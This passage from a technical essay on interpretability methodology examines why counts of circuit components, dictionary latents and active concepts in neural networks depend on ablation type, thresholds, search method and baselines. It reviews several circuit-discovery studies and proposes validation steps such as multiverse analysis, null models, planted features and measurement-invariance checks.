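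To get something like PR for one moment, a researcher can apply the same formula to the coefficients of a single decomposition. Suppose 25 lens vectors are active, one with a coefficient of 10 and the others with coefficients of 1. Using the coefficients in place of the variances gives 34²/124, or about 9.3. Using their squares, which correspond more closely to variance, gives 124²/10,024, or about 1.5. The same activation has 25, 9.3 or 1.5 active concepts, depending on how much weight the weaker ones receive.

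## Counting the components of a circuit

The architecture defines attention heads and layers, so a researcher can count them in a circuit without training a dictionary or deciding how much weight to give faint concepts. But several parts of a network may be able to do the same job, in which case the size of a circuit can have more than one correct value.

### Four counts of one small system

Suppose a system has one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher ablates a component by setting it to 0. A set of components is sufficient if the output still equals X after the researcher ablates every component outside the set. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient.

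Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still copies the input. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {A} and {B}. The behaviour uses zero components if we count those that are individually necessary, one if we count the components in a smallest sufficient set, and two if we count every component that belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The table adds three other systems whose components also copy X.

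| The output is 1 if | Individually necessary components | Size of the smallest sufficient set | Components in some minimal set | Number of minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A or B is 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A is 1, or B and C are both 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| At least two of A, B and C are 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The three definitions give the same number of components only for the system without redundancy. When A can stand in for B and C together, the minimal sets are {A} and {B, C}, so even "the size of a minimal circuit" could be one or two.

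The counts also depend on the type of ablation. If the researcher sets ablated components to 1 instead of 0, ablating A in the "A or B" system makes the output 1 even when X is 0. Both components are then individually necessary and {A, B} is the only sufficient set, so the "A or B" system has the same counts that "A and B" has when ablated components are set to 0.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the "A or B" system to show how richer questions can single out one circuit. {A} and {B} both reproduce the system's ordinary behaviour, and preferring small circuits doesn't help choose between them because A and B are interchangeable. But suppose an explanation must also predict the output when someone forces A to 1. The real output is then always 1. The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. Only {A, B} predicts every such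 intervention correctly, so the count under this stricter requirement is two. The smallest set that reproduces ordinary behaviour still has one component.

### How circuit discovery arrives at a size

A standard task for circuit discovery is indirect object identification, in which a model should complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The researcher begins by drawing the model's computation as a graph, which can be done in more than one way. For GPT-2 small, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses a graph with 2,041 edges, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) uses one with 32,491. The second graph is larger because it has 36 edges from each earlier component to a layer's attention block, one for each of the three inputs of each of the 12 heads, where the first graph has a single edge. A circuit of 200 edges is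 about 10% of the first graph and 0.6% of the second.

The researcher then writes a corrupted version of each prompt, for instance one in which Anna gives the book and the right answer is "Tom". To ablate an edge, the researcher replaces the value it carries with zero, with an average, or with its value on the corrupted prompt. A metric measures the damage, such as how far the model still prefers "Anna" to "Tom". The score of an edge e is

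average over prompts of (metric with e ablated − metric with nothing ablated).

Computing this exactly for thousands of edges is slow, so most researchers estimate it from gradients. They then rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep those above a cutoff. Suppose five edges supply 50%, 30%, 12%, 5% and 3% of the model's preference for the right name, and their effects simply add. The smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the preference has two edges, the smallest that keeps 90% has three, and the smallest that keeps 95% has four.

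When components are redundant, their effects do not simply add, and the direction of the experiment matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares noising, which inserts corrupted values into a run on the clean prompt, with denoising, which restores clean values in a run on the corrupted prompt. For example, in the "A or B" system, X could be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

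- Noising A or B alone has no effect, so a method that scores each component separately finds none.
- A greedy method removes A for good, discovers that B has become indispensable, and finds one.
- Denoising either component alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so a researcher who denoises finds two.

With "A and B", noising finds both components and denoising can miss one or both. Most methods rely on noising, so they tend to undercount redundant components. Chen and colleagues recommend combining noising and denoising. Their proofs assume that components combine as AND, as OR or by addition, which idealises a real network.

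In the same framework, a minimal circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs only one branch of each OR. A network with ten separate ORs, each with two interchangeable branches, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits, all the same size. The evidence can therefore determine the size of a minimal circuit without identifying a unique circuit.

The quality of the search also affects the size of the circuit it finds. Senthil Kumar gives every removed edge its value from the corrupted prompt and looks for the smallest number of edges that keeps accuracy within five percentage points of the full graph's. This minimum is well defined for fixed weights and prompts, but if a search finds a circuit of 100 edges, we know only that the minimum is at most 100. In Senthil Kumar's experiments on unmodified models, removing edges in random order left circuits about 13 times as large, on average, as those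 left by a standard gradient method.

Senthil Kumar also retrained the models to route each behaviour through fewer edges. Across eight models and four tasks, the new circuits were on average about an eighth the size of those the gradient method found in the original weights. Some were small enough to test every subset of their edges, which takes 8,192 tests for a circuit with 13 edges. Of 19 such circuits, 11 were exactly minimal and the other eight contained edges that could be removed. Two networks can perform a task about equally well with circuits of very different sizes, so a circuit's size describes the weights as well as the behaviour.

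### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the search problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough to examine completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When they ran each possible subnetwork by itself, 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

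For each of the 85 subnetworks, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates. XOR can be computed as "P or Q, but not both" or as "P without Q, or Q without P", and a neuron's activations often fit more than one gate. The subnetworks had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

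These totals include circuits that contain smaller valid circuits. By this count, "A or B" has three circuits, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, though only the first two are minimal. The number of minimal circuits is therefore lower than 85. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected because its circuit has one more node. They accept that language models may behave differently from such small networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

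### New samples and new settings

In their later variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues turned to language models, where nobody can list every circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. When they repeatedly resampled the same set of prompts and reran the whole discovery procedure, the index averaged about 0.56, the value for two circuits of 100 edges that share 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.80.

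They also ran seven versions of the gradient method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying the approximation, the way of combining scores and the ablation. The circuit error in the table is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Task | Circuit sizes | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a later year than the one given | 10 to 33 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 to 12 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
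| Making a verb agree with its subject | 16 to 25 | 0.73 to 0.76 |

A circuit's size means little without its error. For indirect object identification, the smallest circuit had 3 components and the largest had 12, but both had an error of 0.69. Each disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of the prompts, so neither size is a useful estimate of how many components the model needs for the task.

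### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, each of which has only 4,096 subsets.

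In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the model's margin, its preference for the right answer over the wrong one, by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed.

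This is because these neurons have nearly the same activation on every question. Their activations are typically about 2.5 in size and typically vary by about 0.12. They act like a constant term that the model's later steps depend on. Setting them to zero disrupts those steps, but replacing them with their values from another question leaves the steps unchanged. A researcher using zero ablation might report that 12 neurons are involved in recalling a capital, but resampling provides no evidence that any of the 12 carries information about the particular city.

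The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the intermediate step, in this case who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while random neurons never did. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer ranged from one to eight neurons over all questions. For the Lion King question, it had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

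In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more frequent when the model was less sure of its original answer. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a margin above 4. Adding up the effects of individual neurons would produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, and the answer changes once the total reduction exceeds the margin. With a margin of 3, any four neurons are enough, and the group contains three separate sets of four. With a margin of 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must share at least four. The number of neurons "needed" then depends on how close the model already was to another answer. The real effects were also roughly additive, though a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual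 effects.

Even if every two effective subsets shared a neuron, that would not make any single neuron indispensable. In the system that needs any two of its three components, every two minimal sets share a component, but no component is in all three sets.

Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. The selection procedure also favoured neurons that are strong individually. A smaller effective set could exist outside the chosen 12, so a subset that is minimal among those 12 need not be minimal for the model.

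### Thousands of analyses of one task

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same model the same way. The practical motive was the EU AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation, the corrupted inputs, the metric, the threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed, which selected the prompts. Every option came from published code. Every run with one of the discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications.

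In 8,279 of these, or 52.3%, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges. The two extremes were the most common sizes, with about 33% at 10 edges and 27% at 10,000. Someone who asked how many edges GPT-2 small uses for this task could get answers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

A fixed program then described each circuit by whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Two specifications chosen at random led to different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The two most common descriptions were a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1%) and a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

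The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was only 4%, partly because the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 cannot have an index above 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller, and nearly a fifth of all pairs combine these two sizes. The low overlap is good evidence that the procedure's output varies, but weaker evidence that circuits of similar size share few edges.

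To find out which choices determine circuit size, Mahale measured how much each contributed to the variance in the logarithm of the number of edges. On this scale, going from 10 edges to 100 is as large a change as going from 100 to 1,000. The interaction between the ablation and the corrupted inputs accounted for 78.8% of the variance. The ablation by itself accounted for 4.4%, the threshold for 4.1% and the metric for 0.7%.

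An interaction means that the effect of one choice depends on the other. For example, suppose ablation 1 gives 10 edges with corrupted inputs P and 1,000 with Q, while ablation 2 gives 1,000 with P and 10 with Q. The average is the same for both ablations and for both kinds of input, so a reader told only the ablation or only the inputs could predict the circuit's size no better than a reader told neither.

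The choice of metric has little effect on size but the largest effect on the statements. When all analysts use the same metric, the rate of disagreement falls from 73.2% to 59.4%. Part of the original disagreement arises because the metrics measure different things. Sufficiency measures how well a circuit works alone, and comprehensiveness measures how much damage its removal does. In the "A or B" system, {A} is perfectly sufficient, but removing it does no damage. An analyst who uses sufficiency can therefore report one component while an analyst who uses comprehensiveness reports two, and neither has made an error. The surviving sample also underrepresents sufficiency, because the threshold rejected 78% of the specifications that used it and only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness.

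Mahale then compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges. Among circuits of the same size, discovered ones produced conflicting statements in 27.5% of pairs and random ones in 42.3%, so the discovery methods find some reproducible structure. These figures are averages, and the results differ greatly between sizes.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Conflicting pairs, discovered circuits | Conflicting pairs, random circuits |
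|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits agree more often than the discovered ones. A random set of 1,000 edges touches every attention head and layer in the model, so the program always describes it the same way, and the higher agreement doesn't show that random circuits are better. At 5,000 edges and above, the program also describes all the discovered circuits the same way.

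The study is a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it. The percentages depend on which options the software library included, so 73.2% is not an estimate of how often analysts in general would disagree. The study's strongest evidence about circuit size is that published settings produced circuits ranging from 10 to 10,000 edges for the same weights and task.

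### Whether different circuits carry out one computation

Analysts who find different circuits may still have found the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of repeating a token from earlier in a sequence, using tokens that appear with different frequency in the training text.

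The circuits for different token frequencies had different edges, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But edges found only with rare tokens also improved performance on common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most frequency bands gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequency bands also did not disrupt the task. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

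Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a problem with a common method of checking circuits, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a circuit contains one edge from each of ten heads, the test may keep hundreds of edges while the researcher reports ten. The extra edges raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Mahale tested the objection by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of them. Two circuits can agree often by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which is

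(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement was about 59.7%, which gives a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

That conclusion holds for the circuits in the sample, but many of them barely perform the task. The lowest-scoring circuits were about 51% accurate, close to guessing between two names. Comparing two circuits that both fail cannot show whether working circuits share a mechanism. Other circuits were up to 95% accurate, and kappa stayed below 0.05. For these, the low kappa shows that the few mistakes fall on different prompts, but the circuits could still share a mechanism on all the other prompts. Applying the transfer tests of Bayat Makou and colleagues to the more accurate of Mahale's circuits would be more informative.

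In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for alternative circuits by penalising overlap with those from earlier runs. They found several for one task that had little in common. Each was sparse and reproduced the behaviour, and removing it did serious damage. The researchers think a model may have no unique mechanism for a task. Choosing between circuits by faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, is unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size. For circuits from one method, the worse circuit scored higher in 24.4% of comparisons with resampling and 46.2% with mean replacement, whereas choosing at random would be wrong in 50%.

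Even if the objection is right, it supports a claim about the mechanism, not about its size. If a circuit for rare tokens and a smaller one for common tokens carry out the same computation, the difference in size comes from the inputs and the search. To count the parts of the computation itself, a researcher would first have to specify which edges are interchangeable, then count each group once.

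### The effect of a specified intervention

The scores from which researchers build circuits have a clearer meaning than the circuits do. Méloux and colleagues define the target for an edge as its average effect over a stated distribution of clean and corrupted prompts. This average has exactly one value once a researcher fixes the model, the ablation, the metric and that distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point, and adds that a component's large effect does not establish that the mechanism is located there, because another pathway may also be enough to produce the behavior.

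Yavuz's results on capital cities are consistent when stated this way. Zeroing those 12 neurons at the last token of the prompt lowers the margin by 27% on those questions, while replacing their values with those from other capital questions leaves it almost unchanged. Anyone with the model can check both results.

In the "A or B" system, ablating A or B alone has no effect, so the effects of single components are not enough to recover the four counts. Measuring the effect of every subset is enough, because it shows which sets are sufficient, and every count in the table above follows from that. Yavuz could measure every subset of 12 neurons. Mahale's graph has 32,491 edges and therefore 2^32,491 subsets, which is too many to measure, so researchers have to settle for bounds on the size of the smallest sufficient set.

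If a circuit of 40 edges is sufficient, the smallest sufficient circuit under the same ablation, prompts and tolerance has at most 40. If 15 edges are individually necessary, the smallest must have at least 15, provided that ablating more edges never restores the behaviour. In a neural network, it sometimes can. Suppose edge A supports the right answer and edge C works against it. Ablating A alone leaves C in place and the model answers wrongly, so A looks necessary, but ablating both may restore the right answer.

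## Testing a count and wording the result

A claim that the smallest sufficient circuit has between 15 and 40 edges holds for one type of ablation, one set of prompts and one tolerance. A researcher needs evidence that the number does not depend on a condition before dropping that condition from the claim. Six steps can provide this evidence for counts of latents and active concepts as well as circuit edges.

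| Step | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Fix the estimand and the settings in advance | A target or setting chosen to suit the result |
| Vary the settings | A number that depends on an arbitrary choice |
| Run null models | A number that the procedure would give on almost any network |
| Plant a known number of units | A procedure that miscounts, or counts the wrong things |
| Compare methods with different assumptions | A bias built into one method |
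| Predict something outside the procedure | A stable number with no bearing on what the model does |

### Deciding before counting

Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of dictionary size and threshold, gets counts from 8 to 300, and publishes only the combination that gives 12. Readers cannot tell that the researcher tried the other 19. To prevent this, before producing any count, the researcher writes down the estimand and lists every setting a competent colleague could defend.

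Mahale took more precautions than most in the study of GPT-2 small. Mahale posted the analysis plan to a public repository with a time stamp before the main run, drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, and logged every later change, noting whether it came before or after the affected result. Mahale also took every option from published code. This made the list of options easy to check, but it left out at least one defensible type of ablation because the software did not include it.

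The plan should also define agreement, since "the counts agree" could mean within 10% or within a factor of two. Mahale's proposed rule for statements that companies file with regulators requires a share of at least 1 − α of the specifications (80% if α = 0.2) to give the most common statement. For a count, a researcher could require 80% of the settings to give a number between 10 and 15. The researcher also has to choose the width of the range in advance, because a wide enough range would contain any set of counts.

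### Varying the settings

Psychologists use the term "multiverse analysis" for reporting a result under every defensible combination of choices. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed it in 2016. A specification curve, which Uri Simonsohn and colleagues described in 2020, plots the results from lowest to highest above a grid that marks the options behind each one.

Suppose a count of latents depends on three dictionary sizes and two thresholds:

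| Threshold | 4,000 entries | 16,000 entries | 64,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 34 | 41 |
| High | 11 | 12 | 14 |

The counts, from lowest to highest, are 11, 12, 14, 30, 34 and 41. The curve jumps between 14 and 30, and all three counts below the jump come from the high threshold in the grid. Dictionary size affects the count much less. The median, 22, isn't close to any of the six results, so the researcher should report a range for each threshold instead.

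A standard error across the six counts would be misleading because somebody designed the grid of specifications rather than sampling them at random. Adding three near-copies of one option would make the result look more certain. Mahale therefore computes no p-values across specifications. The researcher should also report the settings that gave no result. In the GPT-2 study, discarding specifications raised one metric's share of the sample from the planned 25% to 52%.

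Some of the variation may come from the random seed alone. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran standard tests of one autoencoder five times each, changing only the seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two single scores must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The 3.93 is 2.78, which allows for estimating s from only five runs, times √2, because both scores vary. If five counts at one setting have a standard deviation of 2, two single counts must differ by about 8, so the difference between 11 and 14 could be noise.

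These five runs repeated only the evaluation. Testing a count based on a learned dictionary also requires new training runs. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three seeds each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best with each seed.

### Running null models

A number can be the same at every setting because the procedure always produces it. To find out, the researcher applies the whole procedure to B null models and compares the results with the count from the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

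p = (1 + number of null results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

The added 1 stands for the real model. If the real model were no different from the null models, its count would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose a trained network has a count of 140, and one of 20 random networks reaches 140 or more. Then p = 2/21, or about 0.095. If none does, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the lowest value possible with 20 null models. With 100 null models, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

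The paper applies this test to scores for how well an explanation fits, where higher is better. A count can differ from the null in either direction, since a trained network may well have fewer active latents than a random one. Testing both directions requires doubling the smaller p-value. With B null models, the minimum p-value is then 2/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 39 null models. Testing 12 layers in one direction with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 null models.

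The choice of null model determines which question the test answers. The options below come from the same paper.

| Null model | Question it answers for a count |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Would an untrained network give this count? |
| Random layers, trained word embeddings | Does the count come from the embeddings alone? |
| One block of layers made random again | Does the count depend on what that block learned? |
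| A partly trained version of the model | Was the count the same earlier in training? |
| Shuffled labels | Could chance matches between labels and activations produce it? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Does the count depend on the stream's own axes? |

A poor choice of comparison can make the test useless. For example, if a count is invariant under rotation, every rotated copy gives the same number, so p is always 1.

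*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read sentiment from each layer of BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Every layer of the trained model passed when compared with guessing, but none passed when compared with the random copies, so the count of layers that encode sentiment would drop from all of them to zero.

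The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so "none" does not mean that training had no effect. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Random layers pass on information that was already in the words, so the test measures only what training added to the layers. It is better suited to claims about what the model computes than to claims about what information is present.

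A significant result also does not show how many units are real. If random networks average 900 latents and the trained network has 1,000, the number learned need not be 100. The trained network's latents may not resemble the 900 at all, so all 1,000 could be new, or far fewer than 100 could be meaningful.

### Planting a known number

The opposite of a null model is a system that contains a known amount of the structure the researcher wants to count. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations for this purpose. Each activation has 768 numbers and is a weighted sum of a few dozen features from a list of 16,384. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Other features tend to occur together, and some are hundreds of times as common as others.

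Their measures distinguish the number of latents in a dictionary from the number of features it recovers. One measure matches each latent with the planted feature it most resembles, then divides the number of different features matched by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents match only 3,000 different features, the result is 0.73, and a count of latents includes 1,096 repeats. The researcher also has to check how closely the directions agree, because even those 3,000 matches may be poor. Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary with exactly the right number of entries can still miss almost all of the right features.

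Measuring reconstruction cannot replace testing the count. One type of autoencoder picks its latents one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. In tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this type improved its reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

The benchmark is less suited to testing totals. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 entries, reasoning that dictionaries for real language models are also smaller than the unknown number of features. A dictionary of that size can contain at most a quarter of the 16,384 planted features. To test a total, a researcher would enlarge the dictionary and see whether the count levels off near 16,384, then repeat this with other planted numbers. If the procedure returns 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 when the true numbers are 1,000, 2,000 and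 4,000, its one correct result is luck, because the count barely changes with the true number.

Testing the counting rule separately from the training also helps. To audit autoencoder scores, Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the planted features, along with several damaged dictionaries. A counting rule that gives the wrong number even for the perfect dictionary needs correcting before anyone trains an autoencoder. In the same audit, one widely used score became negatively correlated with true quality at some settings, which repeated runs alone would not have revealed.

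Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". Its features are directions by construction, whereas some features of a language model may not be. A method that fails the benchmark is therefore unlikely to work on a language model, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will. A more realistic test would add a few known directions to activations recorded from the model under study and check how many the method finds. For circuits, the equivalent is a small network trained to follow known rules, like the ones Bayat Makou and colleagues used to check their transfer tests.

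### Comparing methods with different assumptions

A procedure may recover planted features only because the researcher planted the kind it was designed to find. A second method is a useful check if it would fail in different circumstances, as with Perrin's methods of estimating Avogadro's number. Retraining the same autoencoder with a new seed does not meet that condition. *Case Study*, a project page on the validity of autoencoder features, has a grid comparing four sources of evidence: autoencoders trained from two seeds, classifiers trained to read concepts, and analysis of the weights, but only the comparison between the two seeds is filled in.

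Equal totals from two methods are weak evidence that the count describes the model, because the methods can each find 50 concepts and share only five. The overlap is more informative. Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and the same calculation can estimate the number of concepts. Suppose one method finds 60 concepts, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's concepts. If it also found half of all concepts, the total is 50/0.5 = 100.

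This calculation assumes that a concept found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both methods will probably find strong, common concepts more easily than weak, rare ones. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If another 100 concepts are too weak for either method to find, the estimate is still 100 when the true count is 200.

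Agreement between methods also depends on how different the compared systems are. Chanin ranked autoencoders by several standard metrics. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 among very different designs, but only 0.08, barely better than chance, among close variants of one design. Two counting methods may likewise agree that a huge model has more features than a tiny one, but that would be weak evidence that they can rank two models of similar size.

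### Predicting something outside the procedure

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a measure by whether it relates to other measures as theory predicts. For example, a test of reasoning should correlate with tests of working memory. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends this approach for measuring the abilities of language models, partly because it does not require proof that "reasoning" exists as a thing inside the model.

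For a count of active concepts, a researcher could predict that the model makes more mistakes on prompts where the count is high, then test this on new prompts. The prediction has to beat simpler ones. If the count adds nothing once prompt length is known, it may only be an indirect measure of length. The outcome must also be independent of the procedure. Checking a latent's label against the texts that suggested the label is circular, as *Case Study* points out.

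Measures of language models often do badly on this test. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites work by Kovač and colleagues in which the values models expressed correlated below 0.3 with their choices in donation tasks.

Successful predictions show that a count is useful, but not what it measures, as with Rockwell hardness. Freiesleben contrasts Cronbach and Meehl's account with a stricter one by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who requires that the attribute exist and that changes in it cause changes in the score. Interpretability researchers can test part of Borsboom's account directly by removing one concept from an activation and confirming from the model's behaviour that it is gone. The count should then fall by one.

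### When the same procedure measures two models differently

Many claims compare models, such as "model A has more features than model B", but using the same procedure on both models does not ensure that it measures them alike. For example, *GYROval* describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models and compared their answers with people's. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to reject the other, and the correlations between the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. The questionnaires mainly measured personality in people but response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement, in the models. This bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation among models and 9–16% among people.

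Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the trait in the same way in each group. They model the answer to each question as

answer = τ + λx,

where x is how far a person's level of the trait is from the average. As *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains, the loading λ is the trait's effect on the answer, and the intercept τ is the expected answer of someone with an average level. The test has three levels, each stricter than the one before.

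| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers may then compare | Equivalent for counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which trait | The general structure | The procedure counts the same kind of unit in both models |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships with other variables | One more concept adds the same amount to either count |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels | Models with equally many concepts get equal counts |

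Suppose λ is 0.8 in two groups, but τ is 4 in one and 4.5 in the other. Metric invariance holds, so a one-unit increase in the trait raises the answer by 0.8 in either group. Scalar invariance fails because the second group's answers are half a point higher on average when both groups have the same average level of the trait. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* reports this pattern for Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. Its scales passed the first two levels of invariance and failed the third, so it advises caution in comparing the two groups' averages.

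Language models may not show even configural invariance, which is tested first. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that no standard model of human personality fitted any language model's answers acceptably, so there was no point in testing the other levels.

Some psychologists consider the full requirement too strict, and *GYROval* notes that the human survey it draws on fails scalar invariance across populations. The objection has some force for counts too, because a claim that A has more features than B can hold even if the procedure treats them differently, as long as the difference is too small to reverse the order.

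### Two models under three settings

In this invented example, a researcher counts features in model A under three settings and gets 40, 110 and 900. The table gives two possible sets of results for model B.

| Setting | Model A | Model B, first case | Ratio A/B | Model B, second case | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 110 | 55 | 2.0 | 60 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 900 | 450 | 2.0 | 950 | 0.95 |

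In the first case, both counts rise more than twentyfold across the settings, but A's is always twice B's, so the researcher can report the ratio without justifying a particular setting. In the second case, even the ranking depends on the setting. A researcher who used only the first setting would report that A has twice as many features as B, while one who used only the third would report that B has more.

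Before accepting the reversal, the researcher should check that the gap between 900 and 950 is not noise. By Chanin's formula, with five runs at that setting, a gap of 50 is reliable if the standard deviation is below about 12.7. If the standard deviation is larger, the third setting shows no clear difference, and the researcher can claim at most that A's lead disappears there.

Even the stable ratio of 2 does not show that A represents twice as many concepts. The two models could represent equally many, with the procedure splitting each of A's concepts into twice as many latents as each of the other model's at every setting. Varying the settings cannot reveal this failure of metric invariance.

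Psychologists can estimate loadings because each group contains many people with different levels of the trait. A researcher comparing two models has one total for each, and needs something that varies within each model. Planted features can provide it. Suppose that under the first setting, the researcher adds 0, 50 and 100 known directions to each model's activations and repeats the count:

| Directions added | Count for A | Count for B |
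|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 70 | 35 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |

Each added direction raises A's count by 0.6 and B's by 0.3, so the procedure is twice as sensitive in A. Dividing the original counts by these rates gives 40/0.6 and 20/0.3, both about 67, so the apparent difference between the models disappears. This correction assumes that the models' own features are as easy to find as the added directions and that neither count includes false positives, so it is better evidence against a twofold difference between the models than for a true count of 67.

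### Bad settings and shared biases

One objection to varying the settings is that some are better than others, so including the bad ones misleads. Averaging across settings can certainly mislead. In the second case above, A's average count is 350 and B's is 343, which suggests a tie, although A has nearly twice as many features at two of the three settings. The counts at the third setting are so large that they dominate the average. The geometric means, which give each setting's ratio equal weight, are 158 for A and 104 for B, which suggests that A has about 50% more features. Neither average shows that B has more features than A at the third setting.

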